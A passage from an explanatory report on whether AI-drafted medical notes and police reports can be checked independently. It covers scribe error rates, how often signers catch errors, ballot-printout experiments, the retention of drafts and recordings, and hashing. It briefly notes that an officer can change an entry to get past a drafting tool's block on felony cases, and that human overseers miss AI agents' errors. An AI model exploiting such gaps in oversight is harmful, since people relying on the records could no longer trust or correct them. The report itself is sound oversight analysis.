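These figures count systems, so they can't be read as the share of notes with errors. They do help show whether a second scribe could provide an independent record. Because 17 of 20 systems missed mental health details from the same two conversations, an overseer comparing two scribes' notes would often find both incomplete, though perhaps not in exactly the same way. Fox and colleagues found less overlap in their strict count, which recorded 330 cases where one or more products made a particular type of error in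 a particular consultation. In 45 of these cases (13.6%), at least two products made that type of error. That figure leaves out any matching errors that the models missed or refuted.

The vendors may have performed better in the Ontario test than they would in a clinic. They produced the notes on their own premises and signed a statement that they had not edited them. The Auditor General of Ontario points out that they could have processed each recording several times, with no evaluator watching. Accuracy counted for only 4% of the total score, compared with 30% for having a presence in Ontario. There was no minimum mark, so a vendor could have scored zero for accuracy and still won approval. Supply Ontario has agreed to set minimum thresholds in future, but it rejected the recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias controls more weight.

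The Ontario test reflects products from around 2024, so its counts may not apply to current ones. The approved list took effect in April 2025, more than a year before the audit appeared, and scribes have had time to improve. But the notes that Fox and colleagues collected in June and August 2026 still had wrong drugs and missing diagnoses.

The other reply is that the evaluators saw drafts, which clinicians review before use. OntarioMD, which supports doctors with digital tools, has issued guidelines for that review, but the approved arrangement did not require doctors to confirm in the software that they had checked a note. The Auditor General of Ontario recommended such a confirmation, and Supply Ontario said it would work with vendors to find out whether this was feasible. How many errors clinicians catch during review is a separate question.

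### Are notes written by people more accurate?

An organisation that distrusts AI-written notes could ask clinicians to write the notes instead. That might make the records more independent of an AI analysis, but it is less clear whether they would be more accurate.

The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals and clinics for US military veterans, compared AI-written notes with notes written by clinicians. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) summarises the study. Researchers gave recordings of five simulated primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, including doctors, pharmacists and nurses. Thirty raters scored the notes on ten qualities, such as accuracy and thoroughness, without knowing who or what had written them.

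The clinicians' notes scored higher than the AI scribes' notes for every visit. The gap was especially large for a patient with back pain, with the clinicians averaging 43.8 points out of 50 and the AI scribes 20.3, according to Federal Practitioner. The AI scribes also did particularly badly when there was background noise or the speakers wore masks.

These scores measure quality, so a note can lose points for poor organisation without containing a false statement. The conditions also differed from ordinary practice. The clinicians worked from a recording and had no patients waiting, and the raters saw the scribes' notes without the corrections a doctor might have made. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow who led an earlier test of five scribes, told Federal Practitioner that no current research examines the edited note that would go into the chart.

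Other comparisons have been more favourable to AI scribes. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* describes a trial in an outpatient clinic in which AI notes averaged 37.06 points out of 40 and clinicians' notes 34.6. The AI notes were more thorough and better organised but slightly less accurate (4.67 against 4.83 out of 5). The trial compared only 18 pairs of notes, so the small difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, cites a comparison with human scribes across 710 emergency visits, in which the quality of the AI notes was similar for adults and lower for children.

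*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports on a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in the summer of 2024. Thirty-one doctors used an AI scribe with real patients and rated 356 of the resulting drafts against what they would have written themselves. In 18% of the drafts, the scribe had left out something the doctor would have included, and 11.5% contained invented information. Doctors thought that 5.3% had an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it.

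About a third of the pilot's drafts had a fault that lowered their score, which is close to the 31.3% in *One note in three*. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the review instruction alone could change that figure substantially. The doctors in the pilot were volunteers, and they rated the drafts from memory, typically about four hours after the visit. Biro notes that omissions may be the hardest errors for a clinician to spot, because the clinician has to recall details of the conversation without any prompt from the text. The pilot may therefore have missed some omissions. It also had no notes that doctors wrote without the scribe, so it cannot show whether those would have contained fewer errors.

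*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and physician notes for the same visits in five medical specialties. Reviewers found invented content in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes, as Fox and colleagues report. Palm works for Suki, the company that makes the scribe, and Palm's co-authors all disclosed ties to it, but the result is unfavourable to its product. The 20% could mean that physicians often write down things nobody said, or that the reviewers treated as invented some reasonable inferences and examination findings that the physician didn't say aloud.

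Fox and colleagues included no human-written notes in their count of scribe errors, but in their companion paper on judges they audited 98 notes that clinicians had written for the same British and American consultations. All 98 differed from the transcript in at least one way that mattered. The British notes averaged 10.7 such discrepancies and the American notes 7.1. Many of these were missing facts, some of which a concise note could reasonably leave out. Only 43% of the AI notes for the British consultations and 28% for the American ones had verified errors, but those errors had first survived review by a panel of models instructed to refute them. The discrepancies in the clinicians' notes did not go through that review, so the figures cannot be used to tell which notes are more accurate.

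## Does a person's signature make an AI-written record independent?

Fox and colleagues observe that the usual reassurance about AI scribes is that a clinician signs every note. If she corrects the draft from what she saw and heard, the note no longer depends on the software alone, and comparing an analysis with it can expose the software's mistakes. But if she signs without reading the draft, the note is still the software's account.

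Suppose a patient tells his doctor that he stopped taking his blood pressure tablets in May, but the AI writes in its draft that he takes them daily. The signer can catch the error only if she was in the room, remembers the remark or wrote it down, and checks the draft against her memory or notes, because the false sentence is plausible on its own. She also needs time to correct it and a reason to do so. When all these conditions hold, her signature is worth about as much as a witness's.

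In practice, the person who signs often lacks the knowledge, time or motive to check the record. A senior doctor who signs for a junior colleague's visit did not hear the patient. *For the record* (2026), a review of voice technology in dentistry and other healthcare, reports that clinicians in a simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, which would add up to an hour and a half for a doctor who sees 20 patients a day. A clinic that charges more for a visit with a physical examination has a financial motive to leave in an invented one. The software may also have no prompt asking whether anyone checked the record, as in the arrangement that Ontario approved.

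Elections provide the best measurements of how well people check a machine's record of their own actions. A voter is close to an ideal signer because she made the choices herself a few minutes earlier and nobody else knows them.

### When a machine prints the ballot

A *ballot-marking device* is a computer on which a voter makes her choices, usually by touchscreen. It prints a paper ballot, which she can read before feeding it into a separate scanner that counts the votes. The paper is the official record. In spot-check terms, the scanner's count is the analysis and the printed ballot is the primary record.

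Such a record should provide a property that election specialists call software independence. In *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*, Rivest and Wack (2006) call a system *software-independent* if an unnoticed bug or alteration in its software can never make the election result wrong in an "undetectable" way. The system may use software that fails, but a failure that alters the result has to leave evidence that somebody could find. A paperless voting machine lacks this property because its only record of the votes is the one its own software stored. A scanner that counts hand-marked ballots has it because people can recount the paper.

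Rivest and Wack call a system *strongly* software-independent if officials can also correct the error without holding the election again. They put ballot-marking devices in this group because the voter can verify the printout before it goes into the scanner. But they warn that such a system quickly becomes dependent on its software if verification is complex or hard to use.

In *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters*, Appel, DeMillo and Stark (2020) argue that this happens. Their argument starts from the *risk-limiting audit*, in which officials inspect randomly chosen paper ballots by hand until the sample gives convincing evidence that the reported winner won. If it never does, they count every ballot. When the computer count is accurate and the winner leads by 10 percentage points, about 70 ballots are enough to limit the chance of letting a wrong result stand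 to 5%.

The guarantee covers only counting errors. If a voter touched candidate A and the device printed candidate B, the scanner and the auditor would both read a vote for B, so they would share the device's error. If this happened on enough ballots to change the outcome, even a full hand count would confirm the wrong winner. Only the voters could have caught the misprints.

Appel and colleagues also object that the word "undetectable" does not specify who does the detecting or what they can prove. A voter who spots the wrong name can ask for a new ballot, but she cannot show an official that the machine was at fault, because the screen no longer displays her choices and most jurisdictions forbid her to film herself voting. The official cannot tell whether the machine made the error, she pressed the wrong button, or she is lying. Even if officials become convinced that machines misprinted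 ballots, they cannot work out who really won.

A clinician is better off in one respect, since she can correct a note without having to prove anything. But an overseer who opens the note a year later is in much the same position as the election official, because a note the clinician checked and found correct looks the same as one she never read.

Voters also make mistakes when they mark ballots by hand, but Appel and colleagues argue that avoiding an error while marking a ballot is a different mental task from finding one on a completed ballot, and that people are much worse at the second. Writing a note and approving a draft plausibly differ in the same way.

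### How many voters notice a changed ballot?

*Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* describes an experiment that Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues ran in 2019 at mock polling places in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The researchers told the 241 participants that the study was about the usability of a new type of voting machine. Participants voted in 13 races from the city's 2018 ballot on real voting machines, which the researchers had modified to print one race wrongly on every ballot. An observer noted who looked at the printed ballot for at least two seconds and who reported a problem.

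Some groups received no prompting. Others saw a sign or heard an instruction from a poll worker, and two groups also carried a written list of the candidates they were to vote for.

| What voters received | Voters | Looked at the printout | Told a poll worker of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91 | 40% | 6.6% |
| A sign above the scanner | 30 | 13% | 6.7% |
| An instruction at check-in to review the ballot | 30 | 47% | 6.7% |
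| After printing, a reminder that the paper is the official record | 25 | 92% | 16% |
| After printing, a question on whether they had reviewed each selection | 31 | 39% | 13% |
| A list of candidates and the reminder | 13 | 100% | 38% |
| A list of candidates and the question | 21 | 95% | 86% |

Without prompting, six of the 91 voters told a poll worker about the change, and 7.8% correctly identified it in a survey afterwards. The reminder about the official record got nearly all of the 25 voters who heard it to look at their ballots, but only four reported the error. A two-second glance is far too short to compare 13 choices with memory. Voters who noticed the change took an average of 121 seconds between printing and submitting their ballots, while the others took 43.

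The written list made the largest difference. Of the 34 people who received one, 26 voted exactly as listed, and 73% of those noticed the error. The groups were small, and only one of the two groups with lists, the one that also heard the question, reported significantly more errors. The lists were also random, so participants may have checked carefully because they were following instructions about unfamiliar names. Bernhard and colleagues caution that voters' own lists might work less well.

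People may behave differently in a mock election than in a real one, but the available observations don't suggest that real voters are more careful. DeMillo, Kadel and Marks watched voters at a Tennessee polling place in 2018. Half did not inspect their printed ballots at all, and the rest spent an average of 3.9 seconds looking at a ballot with 18 contests, according to Princeton CITP's *Why voters should mark ballots by hand*.

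People can detect changes much better when they are required to check for them. Kortum (2022), in *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, also altered ballots after people had voted from a list, but then required them to examine the printout for changes. They made four errors across 1,440 contests. Few voters do this unasked, so the Ann Arbor result better reflects what people normally do. It is also the more relevant result for a signed record, unless the signing procedure requires a similar check.

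Wallach (2019), in *On the security of ballot marking devices*, instead considers how officials could audit the machines themselves, so that confidence would not depend on voters' vigilance. For example, officials could run test ballots on some machines during election day. Appel and colleagues answer that officials would need to run an impractical number of tests to have a reasonable chance of catching an outcome-changing fault, and that a failed test still wouldn't reveal the true winner. The second objection has less force for medical notes, because a hospital that tests its scribe on staged consultations wants an error rate, which it can get without knowing which real notes are wrong.

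### How many errors do clinicians catch?

Clinicians have more training than voters and more at stake, but there is less evidence on how often they correct AI drafts, and the findings are mixed.

The most encouraging figure comes from dictation. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Some of the reviewers may have been professional transcriptionists, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the signing doctors. A misheard word also tends to look odd on the page, whereas details invented by a language model usually fit the surrounding text.

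*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (2025) reports one such invention. Six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes with the help of AI drafts, and one draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five physicians removed the false procedures, and the least experienced one left them in. That is a good result, but one error is too few to establish a detection rate. The 50 drafts also contained six omissions. When the same physicians wrote notes by hand, they left out the corresponding items 58% of the time, so the missing facts may not have been important.

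Physicians who edit an AI draft may let through errors they would not have made themselves. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (2025), resident doctors edited summaries of hospital stays, some drafted by physicians and some by a language model. They made over 20% fewer edits to the AI drafts. Senior physicians judged the edited versions equal in overall quality, but rated those that began as AI drafts about one point worse on a ten-point scale for invented content. Most of the inventions were minor. The residents may have made fewer edits because the AI drafts were better or because they trusted those drafts more, and the extra invented content suggests that trust played some part.

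People who supervise AI agents have similar difficulties. In the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants reviewed the steps an agent had taken on a computer and missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. Asking these reviewers how well they were checking would therefore have produced a misleading answer.

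### Does the draft change what the signer remembers?

All of these figures rest on the assumption that the signer has something to compare the draft with. For most notes, she relies on her memory, and she usually reads the draft before writing anything down. If the draft alters her memory, she may sincerely confirm a statement that came from the software.

A literature search found no experiment on whether reading an AI-written note changes what a clinician remembers of the visit, but research on other tasks gives some reason for concern. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) reports that AI did this in witness interviews, and *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024) reports that AI-edited images and videos can implant false memories. People in both studies were given material from outside, as a doctor is with a draft, but they had not signed anything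 or taken professional responsibility for it. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) reports that people misremember which ideas and sentences they produced with AI and which without. A doctor who made that mistake could take the scribe's sentence for her own and see no need to check it.

A machine's suggestion can also override an expert's judgement without changing any memory. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside what they believed were an AI product's suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experiment used a simulated product, and reading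 a scan differs from recalling a conversation. But the radiologists could see the image throughout, which is better evidence than a signer's memory of the patients they saw that morning.

The ballot experiment found something close to this effect. Of the 44 participants who reported a discrepancy in the survey, five thought they might have made the mistake themselves. The machine had changed one voter's choice for Congress, and she did not remember voting for the member shown on the paper, but she accepted that she might have.

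A clinician could protect herself by writing down a few facts, such as medicines, allergies and what she examined, before she opens the draft. That would give her something like the voters' list, but nobody seems to have measured how much this helps with medical notes.

### What a signature is worth

Let *d* be the share of a draft's errors that signers correct. Suppose a scribe writes 1,000 notes, 100 of them contain one false statement each, and *d* is 40%. The signers correct 40 notes and leave 60 wrong. If they introduce no new errors, the share of wrong notes falls from 10% to 6%.

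How much this helps a spot-check depends on what the analysis used. If an AI system summarises the signed notes, the 40 corrections make the summary more accurate. But the other 60 errors are then in both the notes and the summary, so comparing the two cannot reveal them.

The signature makes the record partly independent only if the analysis bypassed the signer. Suppose the scribe's software also fills a research database straight from the unsigned drafts. The database then contains all 100 errors and the signed notes repeat 60 of them, so the share of repeated errors, *s*, is 0.6. In general *s* = 1 − *d*, and the visible error rate *e*(1 − *s*) becomes

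*e* × *d*

which is 10% × 0.4, or 4%. The amount that the overseer can see is directly proportional to the signers' detection rate. If each note supplies one claim to the database, her results look like this:

| Share of errors that signers catch (*d*) | Notes still wrong, out of 1,000 | Chance of at least one visible error in 60 claims | Upper limit on the database's error rate after 60 matches |
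|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 93 | 33% | 74% |
| 40% | 60 | 91% | 12% |
| 86% | 14 | 99.5% | 5.7% |

The top and bottom rows use the rates of the unprompted voters and the best-performing group in Ann Arbor. If signers were as inattentive as the unprompted voters, most of the database could be wrong even if the sample were clean. If they were as careful as the best group, the notes would be almost as useful as records that the software had no part in.

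An organisation therefore has to measure *d* before it can rely on its signatures. It could insert known errors into drafts from staged consultations, have clinicians review them at the end of an ordinary working day, and count how many errors remain in the signed notes. If the clinicians know that the drafts contain errors, they will probably look harder than usual, as Kortum's participants did. Counting the changes between drafts and signed notes is not enough, because it leaves out the errors that signers missed.

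It should also measure *d* separately for different kinds of error. Suppose half of the 100 errors are inventions and half are omissions, and signers catch 70% of the inventions and 10% of the omissions. The average is still 40%, but 45 of the 50 omissions remain in the signed notes. A claim in the database that a patient reported no side effects would then be checked against notes in which signers had corrected few omissions.

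## What can be checked after the recording or the first draft is deleted?

A hospital can stage consultations to find out how many errors its clinicians catch. To measure this in real consultations, it needs the recording, the software's draft and the version the clinician signed. Many organisations keep only the signed version. How much a checker can still establish depends on which of the other two were kept.

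American police reports are a useful case because Axon, which makes the popular drafting tool Draft One, has published an account of what the tool stores. Axon also supplies more body-worn cameras to US police departments than any other company.

### From the body camera to the signed report

According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), a report usually takes shape in four steps:

1. The officer stops recording, and the camera's audio uploads to Axon's evidence storage service. Speech recognition software turns it into a transcript.
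2. The officer selects one or more recordings and enters the type of incident, the seriousness of the charge and whether she made an arrest. She can also type or dictate details that the microphone did not pick up.
3. A language model writes a narrative from the transcript and those details, and leaves bracketed gaps where it lacks information. It works from the words alone and does not look at the video.
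4. The officer edits the draft and types her name under a statement that she has reviewed it, that it matches her recollection and that she is willing to testify to its accuracy. She then submits the report or pastes the text into her department's own records system.

As of May 2026, these steps leave the following behind:

| Material | What remains |
|---|---|
| Recording | Audio and video, until the department's retention period ends |
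| Transcript | The text, alongside the recording |
| Details the officer typed or dictated | A log entry that she added some, but not her words |
| First draft | The unedited text, but only if the department has switched on retention |
| Edited versions | Nothing, apart from the final report |
| Sign-off | A log entry with the officer's name and the full statement she signed |
| Final report | The text, in the department's records system |

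Draft retention is available only in the United States and is off by default. Axon says this gives departments time to update their policies first. Before accepting a draft, an officer can ask for a shorter or longer one, or add details and generate a new one. It is unclear from the guide whether the software also keeps the drafts she replaced.

The log alone can be informative. Draft One is blocked by default for felonies and for incidents that end in an arrest, though departments can lift the block. If an officer enters "felony", is blocked, and then changes her answer to get a draft, the log records both requests. The log is less helpful for checking whether she reviewed the text, because an officer who works in the evidence service can copy up to half of a draft in short pieces before the software prompts her to sign anything.

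Some users may be unable to compare the draft with the recording. By default, a new user role gives access to transcripts but not to footage. Officers in that role can still generate drafts, but they can check a draft only against the transcript it came from, so a misheard word would appear in both.

### What the Electronic Frontier Foundation found in 2025

Draft One used to keep less than it does now. In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group that opposes AI-written police reports, reported that the software saved neither the first draft nor any later version. EFF based this on user manuals and public records from police departments. Once the officer pasted the text into her report and closed the window, her memory was the only record of which sentences the AI had written.

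Axon made this choice deliberately. At a recorded panel discussion, one of its senior product managers said that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police customers and prosecutors. A colleague added that nobody expects an officer with a word processor to save every draft. Axon gave a similar reply to the investigation, saying that the software logs each use and that police have only ever kept final reports.

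Axon is right about past practice, but the comparison with a word processor leaves out a difference in authorship. Old drafts mattered little because an officer typed the whole report, so nobody needed a draft to prove that every sentence was hers. With Draft One, a sentence can come from the officer or from the model. EFF therefore argues that the AI's version and the officer's version are separate records with different authors.

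The logs were also hard to use in 2025. EFF found no way to export a list of the officers who had used Draft One, so an auditor might have had to open hundreds of individual logs. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not list their AI-assisted reports. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 such reports from about four months, but only because it required a disclosure in each one and could search for the words "Draft One". Axon has since added a usage report that shows how often officers across a department use the tool, but not what it wrote for them.

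### Which disputes need the first draft?

The recording can settle many disputes over what happened. *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes an error that Australia's ABC News reported in October 2026. Draft One, an AI tool that police were testing on a past case, wrote that someone with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life. According to the officer who reviewed the body-camera footage, the woman had said there were no threats. Police caught the mistake, but if they had kept only the report, any later analysis that relied on it would have repeated the error.

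Footage can also expose a false account when nobody has kept the AI's output. Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* describes a lawsuit over immigration enforcement in Chicago. At least one federal agent had used ChatGPT to prepare a report on his use of force. Judge Sara Ellis found discrepancies between official accounts and the video, and questioned the agents' credibility. An appeals court later vacated her preliminary injunction because the dispute had become moot. The video could show that an account was wrong, but not whether the agent or ChatGPT had introduced the error.

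Whether the officer or the AI wrote a passage can matter a great deal to both the officer and the defendant. EFF gives the example of an officer whose testimony contradicts her report. She could say the AI wrote the contradictory passage, and without the first draft it would be hard to prove otherwise. If the draft survives and doesn't contain the passage, she must have added it herself.

A passage that appears in the draft may still have come from the officer. Suppose a draft includes a statement that a man reached for his waistband, but nobody mentions this on the recording. The model may have invented it, or the officer may have typed it in the box for extra details. Axon's log would show that she typed something but not what it was. Running the recording through the software again would not settle which happened, because a language model can write a different draft each time and the company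 may have updated the model since.

Some claims cannot be checked against either the recording or the draft. If the officer writes that she feared for her safety, or that she saw a knife outside the camera's view, a checker has only her word and whatever other witnesses remember.

Deleting first drafts also hides the errors that officers correct. In December 2025, AI software in Heber City, Utah, wrote in a police report that an officer had turned into a frog. A sergeant told FOX 13, for *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*, that the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background. The department was testing two rival products, Draft One and Code Four. Sims attributes the error to Draft One in *That time when an AI police report hallucinated an officer* and adds that the officer removed it before submitting the report. FOX 13's piece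 is mainly about Code Four, so it is less certain which product was responsible. The public knows of the error because the sergeant talked about it, since the final report would not have shown it.

A department that wants to measure error rates needs a record of the mistakes officers corrected as well as those they missed. Suppose it compares 200 final reports with their recordings and finds 12 false statements. The software may have made only those 12 errors, with officers catching none, or it may have made 120, with officers catching 90%. The department would need better review in the first case and better software in the second, but it can't tell which case it is in without the first drafts.

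Axon offers two settings to make officers read their drafts, but neither measures how many real errors the officers catch. One requires the officer to change a set share of the words, between 10% and 40%. Moving words around counts as a change, so she can meet the requirement without correcting any facts. Police in Warren, Michigan, set the figure at 10%, according to WXYZ's *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*. The other setting inserts absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of highly trained squirrels, and blocks the report until the officer deletes them. An officer who only skims the draft will notice those sentences, but to notice an invented threat she would have to remember what the woman said or listen to the recording.

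### What California and Utah require

California's SB 524, now section 13663 of the California Penal Code, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers official reports that AI has written in full or in part. It imposes four main duties:

- The report must name the AI program and state prominently that AI helped to write it.
- The officer must sign to verify that she reviewed the report and that its facts are true.
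- The department must keep the first draft, defined as the initial text "produced solely by artificial intelligence", for as long as it keeps the report.
- For the same period, the department must keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which video and audio footage, if any, went into the report.

The section does not require the department to keep the footage. If the department deletes a recording on its normal schedule, the audit trail will identify a file that no longer exists. A checker could then compare the draft with the report and see what the officer changed, but could not tell whether either was true. The audit trail also doesn't have to include what the officer typed or dictated. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, amendments in the Assembly narrowed the audit trail requirements.

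Utah's law requires much less. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or SB 180, has been in force since May 2025. A report that contains AI-generated content must say so, and its author must certify that she has read and reviewed it for accuracy. The law does not require anyone to keep drafts. In 2026 the state senator who sponsored it proposed *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), which would have made departments publish which safeguards they switch on, including minimum edits and inserted errors. The Senate passed the bill 28 to 0, but FastDemocracy, a site that tracks bills, shows no House vote before it was filed away in March.

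The clearest effect of California's law so far is a change to Axon's product. Axon announced draft retention for December 2025, two months after the governor signed SB 524, and said the feature supports new legislation. To keep drafts, a department still has to turn retention on. If it keeps reports longer than recordings, it must also leave off a second setting that deletes each draft along with its footage. Axon warns its customers about this. It also warns that when a department redacts a narrative to seal part of a case, the software deletes the whole original draft, so a department that wants to keep the draft should download a copy first.

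An Arizona case offers some evidence on how much disclosing AI use helps on its own. ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* describes two decisions by Daniel Fenzel, a Maricopa County court commissioner who decides whether police had enough evidence for an arrest. In one, a drink-driving case, the police report disclosed that the AI tool Truleo had helped write it and that all facts came from the officer's own account, but that account was not attached. Fenzel wrote that he could not meaningfully weigh the allegations without knowing what the AI had contributed, and he released the suspect.

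The second case followed an arrest in Gilbert in November 2026 and involved a Draft One report. Fenzel rejected the most serious charge because the facts in the report did not support it. He accepted the lesser charges but gave the report limited weight, again because it didn't explain how much the AI had contributed. Gilbert police say they know of no other commissioner in the county who has raised the issue, so these decisions may not be typical. But both reports carried the kind of disclosure that Utah requires, and the court could see from it that there was a question about authorship but could not use it to help answer that question.

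The Truleo case also shows that which records need to be kept depends on the product. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* explains that some tools work from facts the officer types and others from a spoken interview. For those tools, the officer's own words are the closest thing to a raw capture, and a body-camera recording may not cover the same facts.

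### Two earlier cases: Xerox and Whisper

Long before AI wrote reports, offices commonly scanned their paper files and shredded the originals, assuming that a bad scan would be visibly blurred. In 2013 the German computer scientist David Kriesel showed that some Xerox machines produced sharp copies with the wrong numbers. One copied building plan labelled three rooms as 14.13 square metres each, where the original had 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42.

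The compression caused the error. To save space, the machine stored one copy of small patches of the page that looked alike and reused it for each of them. If it wrongly matched a 6 with an 8, it printed a clear 8. A reader might become suspicious when a large room has the same area as a small one, but would have no such reason to doubt a wrong figure in a column of invoices. In either case, the right number could be recovered only from the paper original. Xerox released a software update, but it could not correct the scans of pages that offices had already thrown away.

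Speech recognition can fail in a similar way. Koenecke and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, tested OpenAI's Whisper model on recorded interviews. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, such as by adding violence or a false association. Inventions were more common for people who paused for longer, including speakers with aphasia, a language disorder. The invented text read like normal speech, so a reader of the transcript would have had little reason to doubt it.

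Koenecke and colleagues could count the fabricated passages in Whisper's transcripts because they had the audio. Later that year, the Associated Press reported that Nabla, a medical transcription tool built on Whisper, deleted its recordings for data safety reasons. A doctor who read a note the same afternoon could still check it against her memory of the visit, but an overseer reading it a year later would have had nothing to compare it with.

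The 1% figure comes from 2023 software and is a poor guide to how often current tools invent text, but current tools do still make mistakes. Axon tells officers that transcripts can contain misheard words and may lack information, and its software marks recordings with poor sound as not recommended. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, cites customer reports that Draft One does worse in loud places and with long interviews or pursuits. One of the medical scribes that Fox and colleagues tested in 2026 wrote down an inaudible answer as an aspirin allergy. Finding such an error requires the recording, whether the speech software or the language model caused it.

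### Reasons to delete, and some answers

The strongest reason to delete recordings is privacy. A body camera films the inside of people's homes, often during a crisis, and a medical recording contains far more than the doctor would write down. A thief or a curious employee cannot misuse a file that no longer exists. Patients may also speak less freely if they know that someone could listen years later.

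Storage cost is a weaker reason to delete recordings, except for video. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day for ten minutes each produces about 3.3 hours of audio. At 32 kilobits per second, which is adequate for speech, that is 48 megabytes a day, or roughly 11 gigabytes over 220 working days, which fits on a cheap memory stick. A 500-word first draft takes up a few kilobytes, so storage cost is no reason to delete it.

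Legal exposure better explains Axon's original design. A defence lawyer who receives the draft can ask the officer about every difference between it and the report, including harmless ones. California law says that a draft does not count as the officer's statement, which should make it harder to present the AI's mistakes as the officer's. The Arizona cases suggest that deleting drafts also creates legal risks. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, refuse any police narrative written with AI assistance.

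One way an organisation can meet much of the privacy concern is to keep recordings for a short time instead of deleting them at once. A clinic could keep recordings for 60 days and check a random sample of notes against them every week. A year later, it would still have the results of those checks, even though the recordings had been deleted. If the clinic found that 4% of the claims in its notes were false, an overseer checking an analysis that copies from those notes would know to add about four percentage points to the error rate she can see. Short retention does not help a patient who first learns of a false entry after the 60 days.

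Sealed storage helps that patient. The organisation encrypts the recordings and gives the key to somebody outside the team that wrote the records, who releases individual files for an audit or a court order. This reduces the risk of a leak but doesn't remove it, and the organisation must not be able to secretly decrypt the recordings itself.

The organisation could also keep the raw capture for a random fraction of events. A clinic that records 10,000 consultations a year and keeps 2% of the recordings would have 200, enough for the rough estimate that double sampling gives. Clinicians may check a note more carefully if they know its recording will be kept, so the system should hold every recording until the clinician has signed the note, and only then draw the 2% and delete the rest. If some patients refuse to let the clinic keep their recordings, the estimate covers only those who agreed.

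Keeping a random 2% of recordings is a good way to estimate error rates, but it rarely helps settle a dispute about one patient's consultation, because there is a 98% chance that the recording was deleted. A sample of 200 recordings also has only an 18% chance of including an error that occurs once in a thousand consultations. Police departments would therefore need to keep the footage of every arrest and use of force, but could keep only a random sample of footage from routine calls.

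### The minimum to keep

Apart from the recordings, everything a checker needs is text, so an organisation can keep that text for every event for as long as it keeps the final report.

| Item | What it allows a checker to establish |
|---|---|
| The recording, for serious events and a random fraction of the others | Whether people said and did what the report claims |
| The transcript and anything the officer or clinician typed or dictated | Whether a false statement came from a misheard word, from the person or from the language model |
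| The first draft | What the model wrote and, together with the recording, how often it was wrong |
| The signed report | What the signer changed and, together with the draft and the recording, what share of the errors she caught |
| A log of who used the software, when, in which version and on which recordings | Which reports AI helped to write, and which files belong together |
| A list of events from another source, such as emergency calls or appointments | Whether any recordings or reports are missing |

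An American police department that turns on draft retention in Draft One already has most of this. The main gap is the details that the officer types or dictates, which Axon does not store. Departments can narrow this gap by having officers describe what they see aloud while the camera is running. Axon recommends this because it produces better drafts, but it also puts the officer's words in the recording, where a checker can hear them.

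## What do hash chains, timestamps and signatures prove about a record?

A police department that keeps the recording, the first draft and the signed report may still have to show, two years later, that nobody has changed them. The department or its supplier controls the servers that hold the files, and either may have a reason to alter a file. Courts have long dealt with the same problem in physical evidence through the *chain of custody*, a record of who held an item and when.

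Suppose an officer finds a knife at a crime scene. She seals it in a numbered bag, writes her name and the time on the label, and hands it to a property clerk, who signs for it. A laboratory technician signs when taking it out for testing and when returning it. If a signature is missing or a seal is broken, the defence can argue that somebody swapped or contaminated the knife. An unbroken chain of custody shows that the knife in court is the one that went into the bag. It doesn't show that the defendant held it, or that the officer found it where she said.

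The procedure works less well for computer files, because people can copy a file without removing the original and can change "no allergies" to "penicillin allergy" without leaving a physical mark. A list of the people who held a hard disk therefore shows little about what they did to its contents. Haber and Stornetta (1991) wrote that the task is to time-stamp "the data, not the medium".

A *cryptographic hash function* makes this possible. It turns a file of any size into a short number called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used function, produces hashes written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and even the smallest change to the file gives an unrelated one. The hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" starts with d7a8fbb3, but adding a full stop changes the start to ef537f25. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash.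 If the officer writes the hash of her body-camera footage on a paper form when she uploads it, anyone can recompute the hash at the trial and compare it with the one on the form.

A *digital signature* adds information about who vouched for the file. The signer keeps a private key secret and shares a matching public key. Her software combines the file's hash with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that somebody with access to the private key signed this exact file. If three clerks share access to the key, the signature doesn't show which of them signed. It also doesn't show that the signer read the file.

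### A hash chain with three entries

A log keeps growing, so a single hash of the whole file would be out of date after every new entry. A *hash chain* solves this by including the previous entry's hash in the calculation of the next one:

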